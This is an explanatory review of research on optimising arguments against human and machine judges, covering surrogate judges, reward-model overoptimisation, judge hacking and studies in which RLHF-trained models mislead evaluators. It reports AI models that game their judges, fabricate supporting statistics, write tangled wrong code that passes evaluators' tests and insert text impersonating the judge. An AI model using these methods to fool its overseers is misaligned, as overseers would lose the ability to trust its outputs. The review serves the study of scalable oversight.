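Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show that a checker can do without a second debater if the result of a computation stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers in it are wrong. They think this requirement is natural, since people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes could reverse would not mean much. They suggest that many tasks could meet it by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. But they measure the fraction of errors over the questions used in that particular computation, and a persuader can influence which questions those are. Asking more people or rewording the questions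 helps with scattered mistakes, but not with mistakes that most people make however the question is worded.

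## What a persuader must know about the judge

Writing many drafts of an argument helps a persuader only if they can tell which draft will work. To find out, they have to test the drafts on the person they want to convince, on other people, or on a model of how people react.

### Grades of access

The table lists what a persuader might have to go on, from the most information to the least.

| Access | What the persuader can do with it | With a human judge |
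|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge of the judge's workings | Calculate which change would raise acceptance most | Nobody has this |
| Unlimited trial verdicts | Change a draft, see the verdict and keep whatever helps | People get tired, and they remember earlier drafts |
| A surrogate judge | Search against the model for as long as it takes, then show the judge the result | A program fitted to past human choices, or a language model playing the reader |
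| A few noisy verdicts | Compare a handful of drafts, or get a rough idea of what works | Colleagues or test readers |
| One attempt with no feedback | Rely on general knowledge of people | A printed leaflet |

The order of the middle rows is only approximate, because a bad surrogate can be less useful than a few real verdicts. A persuader can also combine them, for example by using a surrogate to make a shortlist and test readers to choose from it.

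A persuader needs only the judge's verdicts, if there are plenty of them. The review *Explainable AI* describes the Boundary Attack, which uses only a classifier's final decisions. It starts with an image altered so heavily that the classifier gets it wrong, then gradually reduces the alteration, rejecting any step that makes the classifier right again. A persuader could likewise start with an extravagant argument that the judge accepts and tone it down one claim at a time. But this would take a great many verdicts from a judge who doesn't change during the process.

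### How much a surrogate helps

Suppose that 1 in 100 of a persuader's drafts would convince the judge, and that a surrogate flags 80% of those drafts and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 drafts, it flags 80 of the 100 that would work and 495 of the 9,900 that would not, so about 14% of flagged drafts would work. If attempts on the real judge are independent, the persuader needs five flagged drafts for at least an even chance of success, compared with 69 drafts without the surrogate.

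If the surrogate wrongly flagged only 0.5% of the bad drafts, a flagged draft would work about 62% of the time, so the persuader's first attempt would probably succeed. If the surrogate instead caught all the good drafts rather than 80%, but still wrongly flagged 5% of the bad ones, the figure would rise only from 14% to 17%. False alarms matter more because bad drafts are far more common. The more selective surrogate would flag about one draft in 77 instead of one in 17, so the persuader would need more drafts, but a language model can write them quickly.

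These rates apply only to drafts the persuader wrote without using the surrogate. Searching for drafts that the surrogate approves would produce more false alarms.

### Why human verdicts are hard to collect

Finding ways to influence people by testing them on real people is expensive. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained programs to steer people's choices in simple games, but considered it impractical to train them on live players. Just to pick the best version of one program, they simulated 324,000 games of 100 choices each. At the flat fee of $0.40 they paid participants, running that many games with people would have cost about $130,000 before bonuses.

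A persuader also learns little about a draft from a single reader's verdict. If one draft convinces 20% of readers and another convinces 30%, the persuader needs about 290 readers per draft to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. Comparing 100 drafts this way would take about 29,000 readers.

Testing drafts on the same reader doesn't solve the problem, because each draft can change how the reader judges the next. A claim may seem truer the second time, as in the experiments on repetition, or a reader who has caught three errors may start looking for more. Using a new reader for each draft avoids this, but the persuader then learns how people in general respond, not how the intended judge would. A surrogate program can start each trial with no memory of the last one.

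### Steering choices in three games

Dezfouli and colleagues began with records of people playing each game without interference. They used these to train a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, to predict each player's next choice from the game so far. An adversary then played against this network in place of a person and learned to steer its choices through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Finally, the adversary played against new people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

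In one game, people chose between a left and a right square 100 times, and some choices won a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square while trying to make people prefer a target square. The researchers fitted the surrogate to 484 people and tested the adversary on another 157, who chose the target square 70% of the time. The researchers compared this with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest, not with a control group given rewards on a random schedule.

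The adversary steered people toward the target square by placing rewards there when they were likely to choose it, and on the other square when they were unlikely to look there. The surrogate tracked each person's choices during the game, so the adversary could adapt to them. For example, the surrogate tended to return to the target after an unrewarded try at the other square, so the adversary then placed a reward on the other square, where it would go unseen.

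The adversary achieved 76.4% against the surrogate, so about three quarters of the effect above 50% carried over to people. Having the right surrogate mattered a great deal. The researchers also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a simple learning rule that keeps a running estimate of what each option is worth. In simulations, each adversary achieved more than 73% against the kind of player it had trained on. The adversary trained on the human surrogate achieved only 55.2% against Q-learning, and the one trained on Q-learning achieved 58.1% against the human surrogate. In vision, too, images built to fool a poor model of human sight had almost no effect on people.

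The second game tested self-control. People pressed the space bar when they saw a common shape and held back when they saw a rare one, which made up a tenth of the 350 trials. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare shapes and had no information about the individual player. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the surrogate to data from 770 people and tested the adversary on 139 others. These players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare shapes came at random. The adversary put more of the rare shapes near the end, when people in the original data had made more mistakes. It still spread them out, probably because people can stay alert through a short cluster.

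In the trust game, a person received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest any amount with a partner. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the partner decided how much to repay. They fitted the surrogate to 232 people whose partner repaid random amounts. They then trained a greedy adversary to earn as much as possible and a fair one to equalize the two players' total earnings, and tested them on 209 and 155 people respectively. The greedy adversary earned significantly more than the random partner or the fair adversary, and the fair adversary left a significantly smaller earnings gap than either of the others. The greedy adversary repaid generously at first to gain trust, then cut its repayments sharply and repaid nothing in the last round.

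These games did not involve arguments. In the game with the two squares, people could be misled even if they reasoned well. The rewards they saw were real, but the adversary had influenced which ones they saw, so the target square looked better on the evidence they had. The closest equivalent is an argument that cites only true evidence but chooses it selectively.

Dezfouli and colleagues warn that a surrogate fitted to ordinary play may be wrong about the unusual situations an adversary creates. They used small networks to limit this problem. They also suggest testing the adversary on people, refitting the surrogate to the new data and repeating the process, which they conjecture would often work. A persuader who did this would need some human verdicts, but far fewer than one who searched using only people.

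### A hunch that worked as well as a trained adversary

The game with the two squares came from a competition announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019). Its purpose was to find out whether quantitative models of choice influence people more effectively than qualitative psychological principles. Entrants submitted either a fixed schedule of rewards or a program that reacted to each player's choices. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people and assigned more players to the entries that were doing better, which is a way to learn more from noisy verdicts.

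The winning program relied on people's attraction to patterns rather than on a fitted model. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) reports that it led 262 people to choose the target 69.8% of the time. The trained adversary achieved almost exactly the same rate, although the two were not tested on the same group of players. The program rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, so that players could discover a pattern and watch it develop. If they tried the other square, the pattern stopped until they came back. The program placed most of the other square's rewards where a player following the pattern would miss them, or left them until the end.

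According to *Behind RaCaS*, an account of how the team built the program, the idea came from a few informal trials in which colleagues who tried earlier schedules kept saying they thought they had figured out the logic. The designers guessed that people enjoy feeling that they understand a pattern, and built the program around that. Players' interest in the pattern reduced their winnings. On average they won no more than they would have by choosing at random, and those who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28 rewards, compared with 24.6 for the others.

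A good guess about people in general can replace a large amount of data, at least in a simple game, but it may not always do so. *Learning to Lie* (2025) describes an AI assistant that tried to make 25 human teams decide badly. The assistant lowered the teams' scores by a statistically significant amount when it used a model fitted to data on people's behaviour. The drop was not significant when it used a model based on a psychological theory, though only 12 or 13 teams faced each version.

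### Altering the reasons an AI gives

An experiment closer to persuasion used the explanations that accompany an AI system's advice. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), Li and Yin asked people to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, and whether a text was toxic. An AI system recommended an answer and showed how much each feature, such as a person's age or a word in the text, had counted for or against it.

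The researchers collected 15 decisions from each of 42 to 80 people per task and fitted a small neural network to predict whether someone would say yes. It predicted 65% to 79% of decisions correctly. They used the network to alter the numbers in the explanations, with the same technique that produced the panda image. They kept the recommendation the same, and the altered numbers still had to add up to support it.

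The researchers aimed to make people's decisions unfair. In the income task, for example, they pushed people towards "yes" for men and "no" for women, and in the reoffending task towards "yes" for Black defendants and "no" for white ones. New participants, between 65 and 92 per task, saw the altered explanations. Others saw unaltered ones from two standard methods, LIME and SHAP.

For each task, Li and Yin compared how often two groups received wrong "yes" answers and wrong "no" answers. The altered explanations significantly widened the gap between groups in wrong "yes" answers for income and reoffending, and in wrong "no" answers for biased texts. For toxic texts, the effect on wrong "yes" answers was only marginally significant. No task is reported to have shown a significant effect on both measures.

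People generally rated the altered explanations as just as useful, clear and transparent as the real ones. The main exception was the toxicity task, where people who saw the altered explanations trusted the AI less than those who saw LIME explanations. Li and Yin conclude from the ratings that people usually fail to detect the manipulation, but the survey did not ask whether anything seemed wrong with the explanations. *When AI Persuades* (2026) adds some support, as it found that misleading explanations for wrong answers did not substantially reduce users' trust scores.

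The surrogate for biased texts was wrong about a third of the time, but the explanations altered with its help still shifted people's decisions. To influence a group, a persuader only needs to know which changes push people in the desired direction on average, not how each person will answer. Li and Yin also used the same method to steer people towards answers that were more likely to be correct, and accuracy rose significantly in three of the four tasks.

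### Language models in place of readers

The surrogates in these experiments predicted choices among a few options. An argument can contain any words, so the obvious surrogate is a language model that reads the argument and predicts whether it would convince someone. Two studies from 2026 found that language models are bad at predicting this.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters mark the replies that change their minds. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. Eight language models, playing the poster, read the replies one at a time and decided whether each had changed their view.

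The models were wrong 41.1% to 46.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some accepted too many replies and others too few. GLM-4.7, the most resistant, accepted 38% of the replies that had worked and 27% of those that had not. If the persuader in the earlier example used GLM-4.7 as the surrogate, the share of drafts that work would rise only from 1% to 1.4%, and the persuader would need 49 attempts instead of 69 for an even chance of success.

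Consulting several models might not help much, because their judgments matched each other considerably more than they matched people's. The models did share some preferences with people, such as favoring longer replies and replies with links. But replies that brought in new material persuaded people more often, while the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also gave too much weight to signs of credibility. A persuader who used them to search for arguments would probably end up with ones that sound authoritative but say little new.

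Even the wording of the task changed the verdicts. When the researchers asked Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to predict the poster's reaction instead of playing the poster, it accepted 17% of the unsuccessful replies, down from 75%, and 24% of the successful ones, down from 84%. The model became much harder to convince but hardly any better at telling the two kinds of reply apart.

The forum is a demanding test. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, so a model could not do well just by recognising stubborn posters. Some replies in the unsuccessful group may have worked later, after further discussion. The newest model in the study was GPT-5.5, and developers have since released stronger ones. Chen and colleagues also gave the models only instructions, whereas the surrogates in the games and the explanation study were trained on human verdicts.

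In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared language models with individual people. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, the participants read three comments from the same forum, gave their view again and ranked the comments by how convincing they found them. Six models then each simulated every participant, using that person's starting view, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality scores.

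The models' rankings of the comments were unrelated to the participants' rankings, with average correlations between −0.04 and 0.02 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). Participants also disagreed with each other, and some ranked a comment first that others ranked last, so even a surrogate that modelled the average reader perfectly would have had trouble predicting individual rankings. To convince a particular reader, a persuader seems to need information about that reader.

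### Does it help to know the individual?

Pohl and colleagues removed demographic details, personality scores or both from the instructions to three of the models. These are the easiest personal details to buy or guess, but removing them made no consistent difference to how well the models predicted people's final views. The details also had little relation to how much the participants changed their minds, so they may have contained little that the models could use.

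Knowing the person's starting view did help the models predict their final view. With it, five of the six models showed no significant overall bias, though they were still off by 0.64 to 0.82 points on average on a five-point scale. When the models had to guess the starting view from the other details, all six got the final views systematically wrong. This is less useful to a persuader than it sounds, because many people did not change their view at all. Knowing where they started therefore helps a lot in predicting where they finished, but not in finding an argument that would move them.

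Information about how someone reacts may be more valuable. In the competition with the two squares, both versions of the winning program, which responded to each player, beat the best fixed schedule by about five percentage points. The winning team's fixed schedule had reached about 64%. Knowledge of people in general was therefore enough to produce most of the bias above 50%, and responding to the individual added a smaller amount. Even that amount may overstate the benefit of responding to the individual, because the winning program also used a different idea from the team's fixed schedules.

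There is less evidence for written arguments. Chen and colleagues cite three earlier studies as showing that arguments by language models can match or beat human ones, especially when tailored to the audience. To measure how much personal information contributes, an experiment has to compare the same persuader with and without it, since otherwise the persuader's general skill could explain the result. It also has to separate facts about a person's background from what the person believes about the question. A persuader in a conversation can learn these beliefs by asking, and can see how the person responds to each argument before choosing the next.

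## What happens when models are trained against machine judges

Language models are poor stand-ins for human readers, but developers also use them as judges in their own right, to grade answers during training and to compare systems. Researchers can replace a machine judge with a stronger or weaker one, and on questions with known answers they can count how often it accepts a false one.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

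*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when answers are optimized too much for an imperfect judge's approval. Human ratings were too expensive, so a large "gold" model replaced the human raters. It chose between pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller models to predict its choices. They then searched for answers that a small model scored highly and checked how the gold model scored them. Both scores rose at first, but later the gold model's score fell while the small model's score kept rising.

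For best-of-*n* selection, the gold score followed the formula *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues found the formula using searches over at most 1,000 answers, and it also held for up to 60,000. Among the small models, those with more parameters held up better under search. The size of the model writing the answers made little difference to where the score peaked, though the researchers compared only two sizes.

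Training the small model on more comparisons also helps, but very slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that the gain from searching grows roughly as the square root of log *M* or of *K*, whichever is smaller, where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the divergence in nats. The paper proves this for a simplified model in which the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution, and the result closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. A persuader whose gain is limited by having only 100 comparisons would need about 100 million to double it. This limit applies to anyone who fits a surrogate judge to a few human verdicts, but not to someone who can test every draft on the real judge.

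In these experiments the gold score is only another model's opinion, so it can't show whether a judge is accepting falsehoods.

### More convincing without being more correct

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on school arithmetic problems, each with one right answer. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems, then judged them without an answer key. When it accepted one answer to a problem and rejected another, training made answers like the accepted one more likely. Zhou ran two rounds of this training and used the answer key only to count mistakes.

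On 1,319 new problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% after training, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. The judge accepted correct answers 31 percentage points more often than wrong ones before training, and 6 points more often afterwards.

The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter on average than those that had passed before, so padding did not explain the change. They were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic errors. When Zhou repeated the training with the answer key as the reward, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed. The original result therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval, not from the training method.

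The low accuracy was deliberate. Zhou made the model answer in a rigid format with little room for reasoning, because a model that is usually right has few wrong answers to get past a judge. This puts a limit on the gap. Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct, *f* the false-positive rate, and *m* the share of correct answers that the judge wrongly rejects. The pass rate is then *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f*. Subtracting the accuracy *a* gives:

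gap = (1 − *a*)*f* − *am*

Since *f* cannot be more than 1 and *m* cannot be less than 0, the gap is at most 1 − *a*. In other words, a judge cannot wrongly pass more answers than there are wrong answers. This limit follows from the definitions, so no experiment could contradict it, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. Training came close to the limit in the experiment, with a gap of 0.74 against a limit of 0.79. When the model could reason step by step, it got 84% of a related set of problems right, which lowered the limit to 0.16, and the gap was 0.09.

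The gap can be small even when the judge is easy to fool. In the step-by-step case, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, but few answers were wrong. A persuader who has to defend a false conclusion is never right, so *a* is 0 and the bound offers no protection.

### Why a panel of judges shares the blind spot

A model trained on its own verdicts might only be learning its own quirks, so Zhou showed the answers to other judges, including two from different model families, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in one of the three training runs.

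| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

The panel did best in this run. Averaged over all three runs, it accepted 65% of wrong answers after training. The other judges were already lenient before training, so the training accounts for only part of their acceptance. In this run, it raised Llama's acceptance rate from 48% to 57%.

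If the three judges had erred independently, all three would have accepted a wrong answer 47% of the time, the product of their separate rates. They actually did so 55% of the time, barely less often than Llama alone. Requiring the other two judges to agree therefore caught almost no additional wrong answers.

Zhou's explanation is that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers. Independent judges would all accept the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time, but these three do so 36.5% of the time because the same answers appeal to all of them. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, the share that all three accept rises to 73%. Majority voting has the same weakness, and so does any other rule under which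 an extra vote in favour never counts against an answer.

Rewarding answers only when all three judges accepted them did not change accuracy, but it raised the share of wrong answers that the whole panel accepted from 41% to 73%. A fourth judge that had no part in the training went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to accepting 85%.

Selecting outputs with a machine judge had a similar effect without any training. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them itself. Picking the program it rated highest out of 16, instead of taking just one, widened the gap between its approval and the hidden test results from 0.20 to 0.59. The share of programs that worked went from 27% to 29%.

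Training against a machine judge does not always inflate the pass rate. When Zhou repeated the training with Gemma as both writer and judge, the pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. Wrong answers from the three runs where it rose also misled a Qwen judge more often. Zhou checked only one of the other two runs this way, and its wrong answers did not mislead Qwen more often.

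### Answering before comparing

Telling the judge to solve each problem for itself and reject anything doubtful did not help much, and it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer before comparing, and counted a submitted answer as accepted only if it matched the judge's. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the submitted answer throughout.

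If the judge's own answer does not depend on the one it is checking, it can accept a wrong answer only by making exactly the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% on these problems. A rate of 71.9% is about ten times that limit, so seeing the other answer must have influenced the judge's supposedly independent working. Zhou also used a stricter version as the training reward, in which the judge solved the problem before seeing the other answer. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs.

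The judge in this experiment could solve 93% of the problems, so it didn't really need anyone else's argument. People usually consult an argument because they can't work out the answer alone. Zhou's coding experiment included a judge in that position, a model with 1.7 billion parameters whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Committing to a solution first slightly increased the gap for this judge, but reduced it from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters.

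Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same problem with a much larger judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In each run, another model wrote 96 programs over 12 rounds, keeping the best-scoring ones as examples for the next round. Half of the score came from visible tests and half from the judge. One task was to merge number ranges that overlap or touch. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs got high scores while failing hidden tests. They merged the ranges 1–2 and 3–4, which do not touch. The judge cited the line of code responsible as a reason for full marks.

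Making the judge solve the task first reduced both counts to zero, because this time its own solution was correct. On a second task its solution was wrong, and the counts rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, was a better judge on the first task, passing only four bad programs even without solving it first. Haiku had solved that task in all three trial attempts, while Opus had solved it in only one of three. A judge's general ability therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will resist persuasion on a particular question.

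### How far the judge's own accuracy matters

Haosen Wang studied this more systematically in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, using 12 pairings of an answer-writing model and a fixed judge. The writers had 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters and solved school arithmetic problems step by step, without Zhou's restrictions on reasoning. The judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and answered only "yes" or "no".

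Average accuracy on new problems rose by no more than 4 percentage points in any pairing of writer and judge, and it fell sharply under weak judges. With the weakest OLMo judge, the smaller writer's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%, while the judge came to accept practically all of its answers. When the answer key replaced the judge in training, the larger writer's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, but the smaller writer showed no detectable gain, so the judge doesn't fully explain the smaller writer's failure to improve.

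The next table covers the smaller writer. The second column gives the chance, before training, that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one (guessing would give 50%). Wang set each judge's pass mark so that it initially accepted 80% of correct answers.

| Judge | Ranks correct above wrong | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
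| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 74% | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 84% | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 89% | 16% | 47% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 76% | 45% | 91% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 84% | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 76% | 43% | 99% |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 83% | 27% | 89% |

Within each family, the larger judge resisted better. To compare judges that started at different levels, Wang measured what share of the gap between each judge's starting acceptance rate and 100% had closed by the later steps. Over all 12 pairings, this share had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's initial ability to rank answers (95% confidence interval −0.94 to −0.14). The interval is too narrow because many pairings share a judge or a writer. Size was not the only factor, since the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge did much worse than the Qwen judge of the same size.

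Even the strongest judge accepted some simple errors. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger writer correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted the answer. Wang examined answers that had fooled a judge and found that most had a faulty plan, such as a missing step or the wrong operation. About a quarter had an arithmetic slip like this one.

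### Does it matter how far the persuader outclasses the judge?

People may one day have to judge arguments by AI systems far more capable than they are. Researchers could estimate the danger by testing the judge if only the judge's own accuracy matters. But if the gap in capability between persuader and judge also matters, a judge that copes well with today's persuaders could fail quickly against better ones.

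In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which is training on a machine judge's verdicts. The model began slightly below the judge's level but soon overtook it. With no opponent to point out errors, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined. It also learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

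Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, and the writer learned to exploit it sooner. But this result fits both explanations, because weakening a judge lowers its accuracy and also widens the gap.

Wang tried to separate the effect of a judge's accuracy from the effect of its advantage over the writer by comparing pairings in which the judge with the bigger advantage was less accurate. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a bigger advantage over the smaller writer than the 7-billion judge had over the larger one. If the size of the advantage determined how quickly training took effect, the 3-billion judge should have held out at least as long. Instead, training affected it 2.6 to 3.5 times sooner, depending on the threshold. A second comparison also favored accuracy as the explanation, but 12 pairings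 were too few to separate the two explanations statistically. The only judge smaller than its writer solved problems about as well as the writer did, so the experiment provides little evidence about persuaders that are far more capable than their judges.

There is some evidence that a weak persuader can find errors in much stronger judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied open-ended requests that have no answer key. They trained small judges to imitate a large gold model, then trained other models to please the small judges. With judges that gave a score immediately, the gold model's scores rose and then fell, as Gao and colleagues had found. With judges that reasoned first, the gold model's scores stayed high. Those scores gave no sign of a problem, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found that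 a model with 8 billion parameters had learned a stock way of responding that impressed judges without doing what the user asked. It had trained against a judge with only 4 billion parameters, but its responses also impressed the gold model, which had 120 billion, and GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment.

### Explanations written without any search

Judges also accept more wrong answers when given a plausible explanation, even if nobody has optimised it against them. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. They changed only the explanation beside each answer.

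The judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average when the answers came without an explanation. That share fell by 12.7 percentage points with a plain justification and by 13.8 with step-by-step reasoning. Arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques lowered it by 12.5 points, so deliberate persuasion added nothing on average. An earlier study of mathematics grading, *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), found that fixed phrases such as flattery or a claim of expert approval raised the scores of wrong solutions by up to 8% on average.

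In Cai and colleagues' study, the explanations also made the judges reject fewer correct answers. The judges' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not clearly change, but their threshold for accepting an answer fell. Overall accuracy dropped by less than 2 points, so checking only that figure would have missed most of the damage. Trippas and colleagues' reanalysis of belief bias found much the same in people.

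The content of the explanation mattered. Generic text that could have accompanied any answer made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. Good explanations of wrong answers also misled the judges on easy questions. The judges could answer 93% of these correctly by themselves, but persuasive arguments reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

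Telling the judges to answer the question first helped only modestly, and the benefit varied between judges. This seems to conflict with Zhou's drop to 1.2%, but a likely reason for the difference is that Zhou's judge could accept only answers that matched its own, whereas these judges could still change their answers after reading the explanation.

### From machine judges to human ones

Some of these results also apply to human judges. The limit on the gap does because it is arithmetic, and the reasoning about panels does too. If all the members of a human jury rely on the same signs of quality, a persuader who improves those signs will win them over together. Experiments on Llama and Gemma can't show whether people share such signs, or how strongly.

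A company that pays people to rate answers could collect as many verdicts as these experiments used. Each of Zhou's training rounds used about 500. Each of Wang's training steps used 64, and the weakest judges were 30% of the way to accepting everything after about 14 steps, or some 900 verdicts. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge took about 50 steps to get that far, or some 3,200 verdicts, which is more than one reader could supply. Human verdicts are noisier than a model's, so the same amount of learning would probably take more of them.

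The error rates do not carry over to human judges. Wang's judges had to answer "yes" or "no" without writing out their working, and a person who adds up 5, 8 and 28 on paper will not accept 31. The judges were also frozen during training, whereas a person might become suspicious after thousands of similar tricks. Neither Zhou nor Wang tested whether the errors that passed the machine judges would also convince people.

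It is also unclear whether the machine results overstate or understate the danger to people. Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge and writer had similar designs and training data, and that people overseeing a far more capable AI might fail in different ways. It may be easier for a model to exploit a judge that resembles it, in which case these experiments overstate the danger. But people also have weaknesses that a language model lacks, such as fatigue and limited time, and a search against machine judges would not reveal them.

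## What happens when arguments are optimised against human judges

People judging an answer can check a quotation against the text or run a program to see whether it works. Wen and colleagues tested whether training a language model for approval still makes its wrong answers more convincing to people who can make these checks.

### Training on a stand-in for human approval

In the reading task, each question was about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. The model chose an answer and wrote an argument for it. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, and an average of 34 tests determined whether it was correct.

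The researchers trained the model against surrogate judges. One surrogate for the reading task imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments. Another imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. In a pilot study for the programming task, evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This crude rule predicted an evaluator's verdict almost as well as another evaluator's verdict did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

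Afterwards, 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and surrogate | False-positive rate before training | After | Overall error rate before training | After |
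|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The model's accuracy barely changed, but the false-positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first row and 18.3 in the last. In the first row, people judged the trained model's answers correctly less than half the time. Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rates only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain the rise. The evaluators did not stop trying either, since the readers used their full three minutes in both cases and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

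The untrained model's errors were often easy to spot. It might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, or invent evidence that had nothing to do with the question. The trained model also invented evidence, but that evidence supported its answer. In one case it backed a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. It also picked out real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, which misled even people who checked them against the text.

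The trained model's wrong programs had fewer of the errors that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. They were also more tangled, so evaluators gave up following the logic and relied on tests. One of these programs passed all the tests its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but it failed the evaluator's first test, so the evaluator was not fooled.

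When the researchers rewarded the model for correct answers instead, the false-positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the surrogates, rather than training in general, caused the increase. But the study used small models (7 billion parameters) and only ten programmers. It also tested each task with a single time limit and one kind of evaluator, so it cannot show how much extra time or expertise would help.

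### A dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training produced much of this result. They found that the code cut each reading passage and showed the model only a small fragment. GPT-4o, used as a check, judged that more than 85% of the fragments contained too little information to answer the question. The surrogate judges saw no passage at all. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the surrogates couldn't have rewarded it for doing so. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model ended up giving the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

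They then trained a newer model with the full passages, using the Chatbot Arena type of surrogate. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the surrogate's approval also rose. When they trained the newer model with the shortened passages instead, accuracy stayed close to guessing. They looked less closely at the programming task, where the experiment's code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the answers. They would be surprised if the length limit explained most of the effect, though it may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

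A longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team, who defend hiding the passage from the surrogate as a realistic model of people who have no time to check long sources. They add that cutting texts is common in training software, though the best-funded companies can probably avoid it.

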